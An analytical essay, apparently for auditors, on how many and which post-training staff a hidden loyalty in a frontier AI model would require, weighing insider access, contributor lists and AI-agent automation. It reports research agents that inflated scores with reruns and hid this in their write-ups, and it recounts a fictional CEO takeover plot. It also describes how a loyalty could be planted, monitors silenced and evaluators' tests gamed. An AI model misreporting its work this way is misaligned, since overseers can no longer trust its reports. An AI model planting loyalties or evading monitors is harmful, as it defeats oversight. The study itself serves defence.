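# Which post-training staff a hidden loyalty in a frontier AI model would have to involve

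## What post-training is and what makes a role necessary

Post-training is all the training a large language model receives after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or agent. A hidden loyalty, which many sources call a "secret loyalty", is a model's intentional, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal. People in many different jobs work on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) after pretraining and before customers use it. A developer or auditor checking whether safeguards would hold needs to know which of those jobs a hidden loyalty would require.

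Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that pretraining draws on public data, which outsiders can write to, while most post-training data comes from private sources. Tampering with post-training data therefore mostly requires insider access, which is a reason to start with staff. Banerjee and Aarne allow for exceptions, such as ratings from ordinary users.

### From base model to product

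Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained on a very large amount of text only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a base model prompted with a quiz question about the capital of Italy. The model may produce more quiz questions instead of answering, because a quiz question in its training text is usually followed by others.

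In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Humans write some of these responses and existing models generate others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In preference training, which comes next, the model writes several responses to one prompt, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy. Roughly, training maximises r − βD, where r is the reward model's score, D measures the drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also covers AI feedback, in which a language model does the ranking. This is cheap to scale,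 but the ranking model's biases can pass into the main model. Some newer methods train directly on the ranked pairs without a reward model, so even a job that looks central, such as training the reward model, may be missing from a given pipeline.

In reinforcement learning with graders, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a learned reward model or a program that checks whether a maths answer matches the reference answer or whether software passes its tests. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety, user approval and fit with its model specification, the written description of intended behaviour. The choice and relative weighting of signals shape the resulting model, so an auditor should care about permission to change the weighting as much as permission to edit the data.

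Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. During training, they test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights at one point in the process. OpenAI lists automated test sets, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and a trial with a small number of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company ran most of the tests on its Claude Mythos 5 model in-house and also gave outside evaluators different versions to examine.

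Promotion is the decision and the technical step that make a checkpoint the one staff or customers use. The decision is fairly well documented. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) finds that senior humans, such as these officers, chief executives and safety committees, still make consequential go/no-go decisions across the industry. Developers publish very little about which accounts can carry out the technical step of putting a set of weights into service.

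Post-training resumes after a model is released. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Each involved new post-training, and staff often tested many small changes separately before combining them. The online essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes frontier models as "never really done training". A safeguard that covers only the launch therefore leaves out much of the time a model is in use.

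These stages do not always belong to separate teams. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes a single team that takes base models through the complete post-training stack to the production model. The same engineers build pipelines for both fine-tuning and evaluation. The advertisement does not specify who can change what without a colleague's agreement.

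| Stage | Role that owns it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Post-training team, with demonstrations from annotators or models | Team documented at Anthropic; sources of demonstrations documented at OpenAI |
| Preference or AI feedback | Post-training team, with rankings from data workers or a judge model | Data workers documented at Anthropic; control of the reward model inferred |
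| Reinforcement learning with graders | Post-training team | Team documented at Anthropic; permission to change graders unknown |
| Evaluation | Evaluators and red teams, internal and external | Documented at both companies |
| Promotion | Senior decision-makers, then release and infrastructure staff | Decision documented; technical permissions unknown |
| Later updates | Post-training team, followed by evaluators and approvers | Process documented at OpenAI; ownership inferred |

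### What counts as a hidden loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives the fullest definition. It calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that researchers can already build small examples that behavioural tests do not detect.

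Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which hidden loyalties differ. Activation breadth ranges from one narrow trigger to the model continuously judging whether the moment is right. Action breadth ranges from a single pre-specified action to whatever the model judges would help.

Suppose a model helps a company choose suppliers, and the principal owns one of them. In the narrowest case, the model recommends that supplier when one particular product comes up and otherwise behaves normally. If only the activation is broader, the model makes the same recommendation for every product. If only the choice of action is broader, the loyalty still activates only for the one product, but the model chooses how to help the principal, perhaps by emphasizing a rival's late deliveries. If both are broader, every task the company gives the model is a possible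 opportunity to help the principal, including tasks unrelated to purchasing.

Open bias is different because people can see it. If a developer's model specification says the model should favour the company's own products, Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with that. Even an unannounced political slant tends to show up in testing because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, a consistent slant appears whenever evaluators ask repeatedly about sensitive topics.

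The sources draw the line between a hidden loyalty and a backdoor in different places. A basic backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that needs no trigger and schemes on its principal's behalf. Kwon and colleagues' two dimensions allow for narrow triggers, so a backdoor that serves an undisclosed principal counts as a narrow loyalty. The wider definition suits an auditor better, because a customer can be cheated even when the loyalty is narrow. It also makes evidence about backdoors relevant to the question of which staff would have to be involved. Banerjee and Aarne say that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in the model's capability, and that the method of inserting them may be technically identical. It is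 an open question whether a broad loyalty would take more work to instil, and so perhaps more people.

Accidental misalignment can look like deliberately planted loyalty from outside. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories in a setting where each reported to a chief executive. The results suggest that the models acted for the executive's personal incentives, even at the expense of the organisation they were meant to serve. The proposed cause is the reporting relationship itself, not anything planted in the models. An auditor who finds favouritism therefore can't conclude from it alone that there was a conspiracy, because the behaviour may have arisen by accident, without anyone knowing about it in advance.

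### Four kinds of involvement

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI development into execution, review and decision-making, which includes authorization. The same division works well for hidden loyalties, except that execution needs to be divided further by what each person knows.

A knowing participant understands the purpose of the work, while an unwitting contributor does ordinary work that someone else uses for that purpose. The data workers who compare responses for Anthropic through outside platforms could be unwitting contributors, as could an engineer who keeps a training pipeline running. The quality of their work would reveal little, since they may be doing their jobs perfectly.

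Approval means giving the permission a step needs to go ahead. An approver may be in on the scheme, or may be relying on a report that omits the one fact that matters. A signature therefore proves that someone had the authority to stop the model, but not that they knew why they should.

Other people are only in a position to notice a hidden loyalty, because their work shows them some or all of the evidence. This group can be large. For its alignment assessment of Mythos 5, which tested for hidden goals and other unwanted behaviour, Anthropic reviewed training data, collected reports from pilot users inside and outside the company, and automatically screened a significant fraction of its reinforcement-learning transcripts. Experts also inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand. Any of these people might have seen something odd, but the model could have gone ahead without their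 agreement.

Only knowing participation makes someone a conspirator. The other kinds of participation describe a person's position in the process, and one person can hold several positions at once.

A role is a function with certain permissions, and it need not be filled by a person. AI agents now perform much of the execution and review. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that automated monitors of its internal AI agents flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. An accurate chart may therefore include a "review" step between training and release without showing how often a human does the reviewing.

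### The test for a necessary role

A route is any set of roles that together could bring a model with a hidden loyalty to deployment. A role is necessary if it appears in every route, and bypassable if at least one route does without it. The size of the smallest conspiracy is measured separately, as the lowest number of knowing participants on any route.

A scheme can require more people than it has necessary roles. Suppose a bank clerk enters transfers, and either the manager or the auditor can release them. A fraudulent payment then has two routes, {clerk, manager} and {clerk, auditor}. Only the clerk appears in both, so only the clerk is necessary. Each route still needs two people, because the clerk can bypass either the manager or the auditor but not both. The second signature is therefore useful even though neither person who can provide it is necessary.

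Small changes to the bank move the two answers independently:

| Feasible routes | Necessary roles | Fewest knowing participants |
|---|---|---|
| {clerk, manager} and {clerk, auditor} | Clerk | 2 |
| The same, but the manager signs without reading | Clerk | 1 |
| {clerk, manager} and {teller, auditor} | None | 2 |
| {clerk, manager}, {clerk, auditor} and {system administrator} | None | 1 |

In the teller case, no role is necessary, but an employee still can't succeed alone. In the careless manager case, the route still involves two roles, but only one person on it knows what is going on. A role can even be necessary without anyone in it being a conspirator, if every route uses that role's honest work.

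The test also makes it much easier to show that a role is bypassable than that it is necessary. A single feasible route without the evaluators shows that they are bypassable. Showing that they are necessary requires ruling out every such route, including those nobody has thought of. A newly discovered route can shorten the list of necessary roles or reduce the size of the smallest conspiracy, but it can never increase either. Since developers disclose so little about internal permissions, an outsider's claim that a role is necessary should be qualified with "on the routes we know about".

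Which routes are feasible also depends on the company. Requiring a second approver removes routes only if the system blocks actions that lack that approval. Later training can also weaken or overwrite earlier behaviour, so a route works only if its effect lasts until the model is deployed and then through each update.

The number of people who work on a model is therefore different from the number who would have to know about a hidden loyalty. Thousands of employees may help handle a bank's payments, but the fraud in the first example still takes two. The long contributor lists that AI companies publish show how many people worked on a model. They can't be used to count how many would have to know, because they do not separate conspirators from people whose honest work a conspirator could use. A large staff does make discovery more likely, since more people are in a position to notice something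 wrong, but it does not increase the number who have to be in on the secret.

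## The case that many teams would have to be involved

The main reason to think a hidden loyalty would take several teams is that frontier developers split post-training among many specialists. Some staff collect demonstrations, some build graders for maths or code, some train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone has to combine all this work in one set of weights. A plotter inside one team controls only part of the training and has to hope that the other teams' training leaves the planted behaviour intact. Evaluators also test the model, and colleagues use it every day for work the plotter did not foresee. On this argument, the more of these people there are, the more of them a plotter would have to recruit, or else hope that none of them notices.

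Published recipes support the point about merging. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a mid-sized open model in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Every stage updates the same weights, so later stages can undo earlier gains. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the model scored 67.8 after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 after two more stages. The drop is small and may be partly noise, but a planted disposition would be subject to the same kind of erosion.

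NVIDIA mixes contributions more thoroughly. It trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on all of its reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with a grader attached) at once, so one engineer's environment supplied only a fraction of the training signal. But this mixing probably also makes it harder for auditors to tell which environment caused any odd behavior in the finished model.

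The argument combines two claims, that creating a hidden loyalty would take work from many people and that many people would see evidence of it. People can contribute without knowing what their work is for, so needing more contributors need not enlarge the conspiracy. But if many people would see the evidence, the conspiracy has to grow, unless the plotter can keep the evidence from them or count on them to misread it.

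### Who is on the contributor lists

A few developers have published contributor lists that sort their staff by function. These lists are the closest public record of the people involved, but companies compile them to thank people rather than to document access, and each company chooses its own headings.

The most detailed list, though now dated, is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It lists 71 people under reinforcement learning and alignment, which roughly corresponds to post-training. Of these, 39 contributed to datasets, 25 worked on data infrastructure and 26 on model safety, with a good deal of overlap. Only 12 worked on the flagship training runs. OpenAI also credited 62 employees with testing the model adversarially, and 47 of them are not listed under reinforcement learning and alignment. Those 47 are the best evidence in any of these lists for the many-eyes claim, because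 they tried to make the model misbehave and had no credited part in training it.

OpenAI listed 168 people under reasoning research for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, without dividing them by training stage. It listed safety staff separately, including 17 people who ran its "preparedness" evaluations, which test for severe risks.

More recent lists tend to be less informative. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from December, has the latest large list that separates post-training from other work. It names 73 people under post-training and 21 under post-training software, or 86 different people in all. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), from April, names 21 people under safety and 28 under a combined heading for evaluation, product and legal staff. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, lists contributors alphabetically without grouping them by type of work.

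DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, groups its contributors too broadly to show who worked on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) puts research and engineering staff in one large group, separate from data annotation and business staff. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) keep that large group. The contributor list from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is even harder to interpret. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai et al., 2026) lists contributors alphabetically, with a warning that some names are internal aliases, and prints a few names twice, so an outsider cannot be sure how many people contributed.

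The table counts each person once within a cell, though the same person may appear in several rows.

| Function | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) | Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | Rufus-Air (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 71 | 168, all under reasoning research | 86, including software | 17 on the stages, 5 directing |
| Evaluation | 24 for safety and policy | 17 for severe risks | 29, including safety and release | Each stage's own leads |
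| Internal adversarial testing | 62 | 4 | No separate heading | No separate heading |
| Outside testers | 41 named | Thanked without names | None listed | None listed |
| Deployment | 19 core staff | No separate heading | 10, plus 24 in infrastructure | No separate heading |

OpenAI changed its headings between the two models, so the columns don't show a trend, and the fall from 62 internal testers to 4 doesn't mean that the company nearly stopped testing. The o1 list names three people under external red teaming. They are probably the staff who managed the outside testers, since one of them had run that programme for GPT-4. NVIDIA's open models trail the strongest closed ones, so its numbers are only a rough guide to staffing at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

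Rufus-Air is smaller again, and its developers started from another company's base model. It still weakens the claim that many people would have to be involved, because 22 people took a model through supervised fine-tuning, six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and preference training. A frontier developer may employ hundreds of people on the same work because it wants better results, sooner and in more domains, so a large staff does not prove that the work requires one.

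### What a credit list leaves out

The lists give people's names and functions, but not what each person had permission to change. One person on the GPT-4 list had the title of reward model lead. An outsider can't tell from that how many others could edit the reward model, or whether an edit needed a colleague's approval. Nor can an outsider tell how many of the 12 people on the flagship training runs could change a run on their own. Perhaps all 12 could, or perhaps only two could and the rest watched for hardware failures.

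The teams also overlap more than the headings suggest. Of the 24 people credited with safety and policy evaluations of GPT-4, 13 also appear under reinforcement learning and alignment. For o1, six of the 24 people under preparedness evaluations and red teaming also appear under reasoning research, including three of the four internal red-teamers. At NVIDIA, six of the 29 people under evaluation, safety and release also appear under post-training, counting one whose name is spelled slightly differently there. Someone who both trains and evaluates a model knows where to look for problems, but they can't independently check their own work, and a plotter with both jobs would have one fewer colleague to worry about.

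OpenAI thanked GPT-4's outside testers for helping to test its models "at early stages of development". Testing an early version could not show them changes made later. OpenAI added that taking part was not an endorsement of its deployment plans, so these testers could have noticed a problem without having approved deployment.

Some people are missing from the contributor lists. The GPT-4 list includes the managers of OpenAI's human data operation but not the annotators who supplied the data. Other people are listed but no longer work at the company. DeepSeek, for example, marks the names of people who have left its team. A former employee may remember something odd and may feel freer to talk about it, but presumably can't check the training logs.

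### The 2025 judgement that secrecy would be very difficult

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) supports the many-teams view. It judged that it would "currently be very difficult" to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but this took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover.

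Of the two reasons, the amount of work bears most closely on the number of teams, though neither is directly about it. More work requires either more people or more time and computing power, all of which leave traces that colleagues could find. But a small group with enough time and access might do a large amount of work.

A broader argument in the report does depend on how many people are involved. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that any of these people can refuse. They say whistleblowers constrain companies in a similar way, because it is harder for a company to act unethically if an employee may expose it. Post-training staff would be a check of this kind, but only if they knew what they were being asked to do. A soldier can usually tell that an order is to fire on a crowd, whereas someone who unwittingly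 contributes to a hidden loyalty doesn't know there is anything to refuse.

Davidson and colleagues also make an explicit exception to their judgement, accepting that it "may well be possible" to insert a trojan, or backdoor. They use the term "secret loyalties" only for systems that serve the principal reliably and flexibly, so their reassurance does not cover narrow loyalties.

They did not expect the difficulty to last, either. Once AI systems do the research and development, an executive with exclusive access to the best ones could have them insert a loyalty without human help. If AI had also replaced the human developers, few people would be left to notice. They did see some obstacles to a first attempt. Other models might detect the loyalty and oppose it, and it might need training so unusual that anyone with access to the training data could easily spot it.

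More than a year and a half later, both of their original reasons look weaker, because Kwon and colleagues report small examples that went undetected and AI agents now do a lot of development work. The judgement is reasonable evidence about broad loyalties in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about a developer today.

### Records, curious colleagues and later tests

In an August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Daniel Filan asked Davidson how an AI company might itself misuse hidden loyalties. Davidson's answer relied more on what a plotter cannot predict than on the amount of work. Customers can test the model through the API, the interface that lets outside software use it, and the company doesn't know what they will try. Some employees might run their own tests, and some of them have deeper tools for analysing the model. Somebody may also look through the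 records of the training data.

Davidson added that a hidden loyalty could be detected long after training. If a company stored the weights of a disloyal model and someone invented a better testing procedure five years later, anyone with access to the stored copy could discover what the company had done. He thought that, given all this uncertainty, a would-be plotter might consider the risk of getting caught too high until quite late in the development of very advanced AI.

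Later witnesses may make an attempt less likely, but they don't raise the minimum number of conspirators. None of them has to take part in the scheme, and some may not have joined the company when it happens. A researcher who runs a new test in 2030, for example, cannot have been needed for a scheme carried out in 2025.

How well deterrence works depends on the plotter. An executive who expects to run the company for another decade has a lot to lose if a test invented in five years exposes the loyalty. That risk may matter less to someone acting for a foreign government who plans to leave the country, or to someone who needs the model to act only once, next month. Discovery five years later also comes too late to prevent harm to a customer whom the model steered to the wrong supplier, or to a country that lost an election to manipulation.

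The deterrent also depends on the developer keeping the evidence that future tests would need. It has to store every checkpoint it promotes, along with the data and graders that produced it, where the people who trained the model can't quietly delete them. A copy of the launch model is not enough if the company updates the model several times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because a loyalty might be present only in one of the later versions. The leading developers have not made public how long they keep such records or who can erase them.

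Davidson told Filan that neither of them knew much about the internal structure of AI companies. He wants companies to keep the training team separate from the evaluators, because a training team that can read the evaluators' code can teach a model to pass their tests. He recommends this even though he thinks the ideal coalition for a plot would include both teams. Separating them protects the tests, but it also means that fewer people see the whole process, which weakens the hope that a plot would have many witnesses.

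### When a large staff protects a model

A large staff makes a hidden loyalty harder to keep secret if its members can see and question one another's work, but much less so if most of them see only their own part. No frontier developer's contributor list shows which situation is closer to the truth, but the Rufus-Air credits are detailed enough to show what an answer would look like.

The Rufus-Air team had a good view of its own work in some respects. Ten of its 22 members are credited on more than one training stage, seven on exactly one, and the other five directed or managed the project. Four people made the major technical decisions together, and one of them reviewed results across all stages. A plotter working on one stage would have had colleagues who knew the neighbouring stages well.

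Individual stages had smaller teams. Each stage credited between two and seven people, including one or two leads, and the last stage, preference training, credited three. According to Chang and colleagues, each stage's leads evaluated their own stage. The published results between stages focus on the skills that a stage was meant to improve. For example, the scores reported after the stage for mathematical and scientific reasoning cover science, maths and coding. A tendency to recommend one company's products would hardly have affected those scores. This is not a criticism of the team, since this was an ordinary research project with no reason to look for hidden loyalties. But it shows that a project with 22 well-informed members can have only a few people positioned to notice a particular problem.

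Suppose that each person who sees the relevant evidence has a chance p of recognising and reporting it, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 73 people (the number NVIDIA credited with post-training) would catch the problem about 52% of the time, and three people about 3% of the time. If only one of the 73 looks at the evidence and the rest rely on that person, the chance is 1%.

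The value of p matters at least as much as n. If p were 5% instead of 1%, the same 73 people would catch the problem about 98% of the time. A person has to see the evidence, realise that it is strange, decide to say something and find someone who will act on it, and p is low if any one of these steps usually fails. People's chances of failing are also not independent, because colleagues who use the same test suite share its blind spots, and in a large organisation everyone can easily assume that somebody else has checked.

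A larger staff also gives outsiders more people to recruit or pressure. Davidson and colleagues think major foreign adversaries will probably have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. If every engineer on a large team can change the training data or a grader without a colleague's agreement, each new hire is another person who could plant a hidden loyalty alone. People who argue that many teams would have to be involved tend to count all staff as potential witnesses and overlook that some might take part.

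An auditor who hears that hundreds of people worked on a model should therefore ask what each of them could read and change. People outside a training stage add protection if they can read its data, graders and logs without asking its leads, but anyone who can change any of that material single-handedly adds risk. Davidson's advice to keep trainers away from the evaluators' code is compatible with this, because evaluators can be free to read the training material while trainers have no access to the evaluators' tests.

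## The case that a few insiders, or one with AI agents, would be enough

Those who think a small plot would be enough start from the point that if one engineer can change a model's training data or graders without a colleague's agreement, it hardly matters how many other people work on the model. Some argue that a few people with the right access could do what the many-teams view says would take many. Others add that AI agents can do, or soon will do, work for which a plotter would once have needed human helpers. A developer has to answer the two arguments separately, since it could have excellent agents but permissions too tight for anyone to misuse them, or mediocre agents but loose permissions.

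### Access instead of headcount

In the August 2025 interview, Filan suggested that a company's head of alignment would be in a great position to plant a hidden loyalty. Davidson had normally thought the best-placed people were the post-training staff who run the fine-tuning that gives a model its personality and goals, such as the OpenAI team that makes sure models match the company's model specification. He had pictured the alignment staff as the people who would test for accidental misalignment. On reflection, he said a plotter would ideally want both groups, because those instilling the loyalty would then be colluding with those meant to detect it. But he considered the testers optional, as long as the trainers could read their tests.

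On this view, plotters would need a post-training insider but could bypass a tester. Davidson gave no number for either. He knew little about the laboratories' internal structure, so his remarks are an informed guess about which permissions matter, and an auditor can't use them to identify who holds those permissions at a particular company.

Davidson agrees with the many-teams side that large conspiracies leak. He said that if a company told all its employees it was attempting a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would backfire, because employees belong to the wider society and talk about anything that notable. A plotter who knows this will tell as few people as possible. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many people would need to know of the plot than about how well people keep secrets.

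Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though there is some overlap between the two because foreign intelligence services recruit employees. They say senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the company's internal reviews. Junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data curation and model weights, and their actions attract less internal attention than an executive's.

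An executive may not have the skill to train a model, and a junior engineer lacks the authority to dismiss a question from the security team. A plot between the two is therefore plausible, though this is an inference from the comparison and Banerjee and Aarne don't say so. A technical lead with both skill and authority might not need a partner. In a solo essay from May 2026, Banerjee puts technical leads alongside senior executives among the most worrying insiders, because they can reach the training infrastructure directly and get around monitoring.

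Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for executives who escape scrutiny. These cases are good evidence that senior people can hold off awkward questions for years, but weaker evidence that one person can act alone, because each fraud involved several people who knew about it.

A much simpler case is better evidence that one person could be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who, working alone and from outside the company, planted a behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 model that let users get around its safeguards. The behaviour was narrow, entered through public training data and served no hidden principal. So a narrow aim doesn't always require a team, but the case leaves open whether one person could produce a loyalty that works across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as limited by their individual access and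 expertise. They also expect the threat of prosecution to deter some people, although the courts have not yet settled how US computer-fraud law applies to employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model.

Banerjee's essay roughly estimates that a hidden loyalty might serve the interests of about 25 people, counting only the most worrying officials and executives, or 500 to 2,000 if technical insiders with access to training infrastructure at the frontier companies are included. Even if the numbers are far off, they show an awkward feature of the access argument: a great many people could start a plot that might need very few participants.

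### When agents take the place of helpers

Banerjee accepts much of the case that many teams would have to be involved. Training a capable model to secretly serve someone would be technically difficult, probably too difficult for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. But the leading companies are all trying to automate their own research, and a plotter with access to an internal AI researcher could direct it to do the work. Banerjee expects plotters to wait until this is possible anyway, because a disloyal model becomes far more dangerous once it can help train its successors. Davidson and colleagues saw the amount of work as an obstacle in April 2025, but an AI researcher could do it without human colleagues.

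*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written by Alex Kastner for the AI Futures Project in October 2025, explores this idea in a fictional scenario set mainly in 2027 and 2028. The chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside and wants the company's models to be loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill to arrange this and isn't comfortable asking his engineers for something that might be treason. But he has a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, and nobody monitors or logs his conversations with it. By this time, AI agents do most of the company's software research.

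| Role | Part in the scenario | Knows the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Gives the order and already holds many administrative permissions | Yes |
| Helpful-only AI agents | Do the technical work | Yes, but they are not people |
| A few security and alignment staff | Grant the remaining access, believing it is for an investigation into insider threats | No |
| Human overseers of the automated monitors | Would normally receive alerts about suspicious activity, but receive none | No |
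| Engineers | Take no part | No |
| Government and a later oversight committee | Share formal control of the company's AI after the fact | No |
| Rival companies | Suspect the chief executive and audit the model, but find nothing | No |

Data vendors, annotators and release staff don't appear in the story. The plot has only one knowing participant, and it can bypass the engineers who would ordinarily train the model. But the chief executive still needs the security and alignment staff to give him access, and any of them could have refused or asked a colleague about the supposed investigation. Kastner makes the company an easy target. It has recently discovered spies, its teams hardly talk to each other, and it has never prioritized security for fear of slowing down.

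Kastner makes four assumptions: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend; checking what goals a system has is harder, so nobody catches the plot; one company has a commanding lead; and its chief executive is willing to seize power. Kastner concedes that the first two are in tension, since developers who can't tell what goals a system has will struggle to know whether they gave it the right ones. The scenario also takes its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast. That pace is the main reason so few people need to be involved, because if agents weren't already running most of the research, the chief executive would have to ask his engineers for help.

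In a footnote, Kastner leaves open whether a plot by a small group is more likely than one by a lone executive. Members such as the chief security officer and the head of alignment would bring their own access, and each person who joins is one fewer who might expose the plot. But powerful AI may make allies unnecessary, and Kastner thinks many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like one-person takeovers, in which the dictator used people who knew little of the plan.

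Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over first. These are guesses, and they include routes that involve no hidden loyalty. The scenario shows that a plot with one human conspirator makes a coherent story. Whether such a plot is feasible depends largely on how capable the AI agents are.

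### What agents can do in late 2026

In Kastner's timeline, the leading company has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI coders by July 2027. Several recent studies indicate roughly how close real systems are to doing post-training research without people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The coding agent was the same throughout, so that the scores would reflect judgement rather than programming skill. The eight tasks include fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and training models to withstand adversarial prompts, all ordinary post-training work. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

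They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

A model that needs 10 hours to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

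Two AI systems, one choosing the experiments and one running them, can now outdo good human researchers on some post-training problems, with no human in between. A lone insider would want roughly this division of labour. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. A hidden loyalty would be hard to verify even for the person who ordered it, because its success depends on how the model fares against tests and users that person can't foresee.

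Models also seem weaker at judgements that have no objective score. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the answers. The best model picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to invent a new post-training technique. The research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The agents had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed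 training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably memorised the published technique scored higher but still didn't match it.

These low scores offer limited reassurance, because a plotter might not need to invent anything. How the agents reported their work matters more for the number of people a plot would have to involve. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which lets luck make a useless method look better, and both noted in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which Kastner's chief executive couldn't have done. An insider who relied on agents like these would probably need technical training, or a colleague who had it, so at present a skilled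 engineer or technical lead looks a more plausible lone plotter than a non-technical executive.

Agents have nevertheless begun to do post-training inside the companies. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on its own from a fairly underspecified prompt. It later updated the story with context from an OpenAI employee. The Decoder also reported Anthropic's estimate that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

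The closest outside look at a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

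Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rely on METR's figures more than on any other source. They calculate that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Their simpler extrapolations give arrival dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

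Lifland and colleagues belong to the same organisation that published Kastner's scenario, so their forecast isn't independent support for it. If the forecast is even roughly right, conspirators will soon no longer need to recruit people to do the work of planting a broad loyalty. But it doesn't settle who would control the agents. A company that could do without human researchers might keep them on to review the agents' work, or might require several people to approve any change to training. It could also leave one executive in charge of the automated workforce, in which case one conspirator might be enough.

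### What could stop an insider who relies on agents

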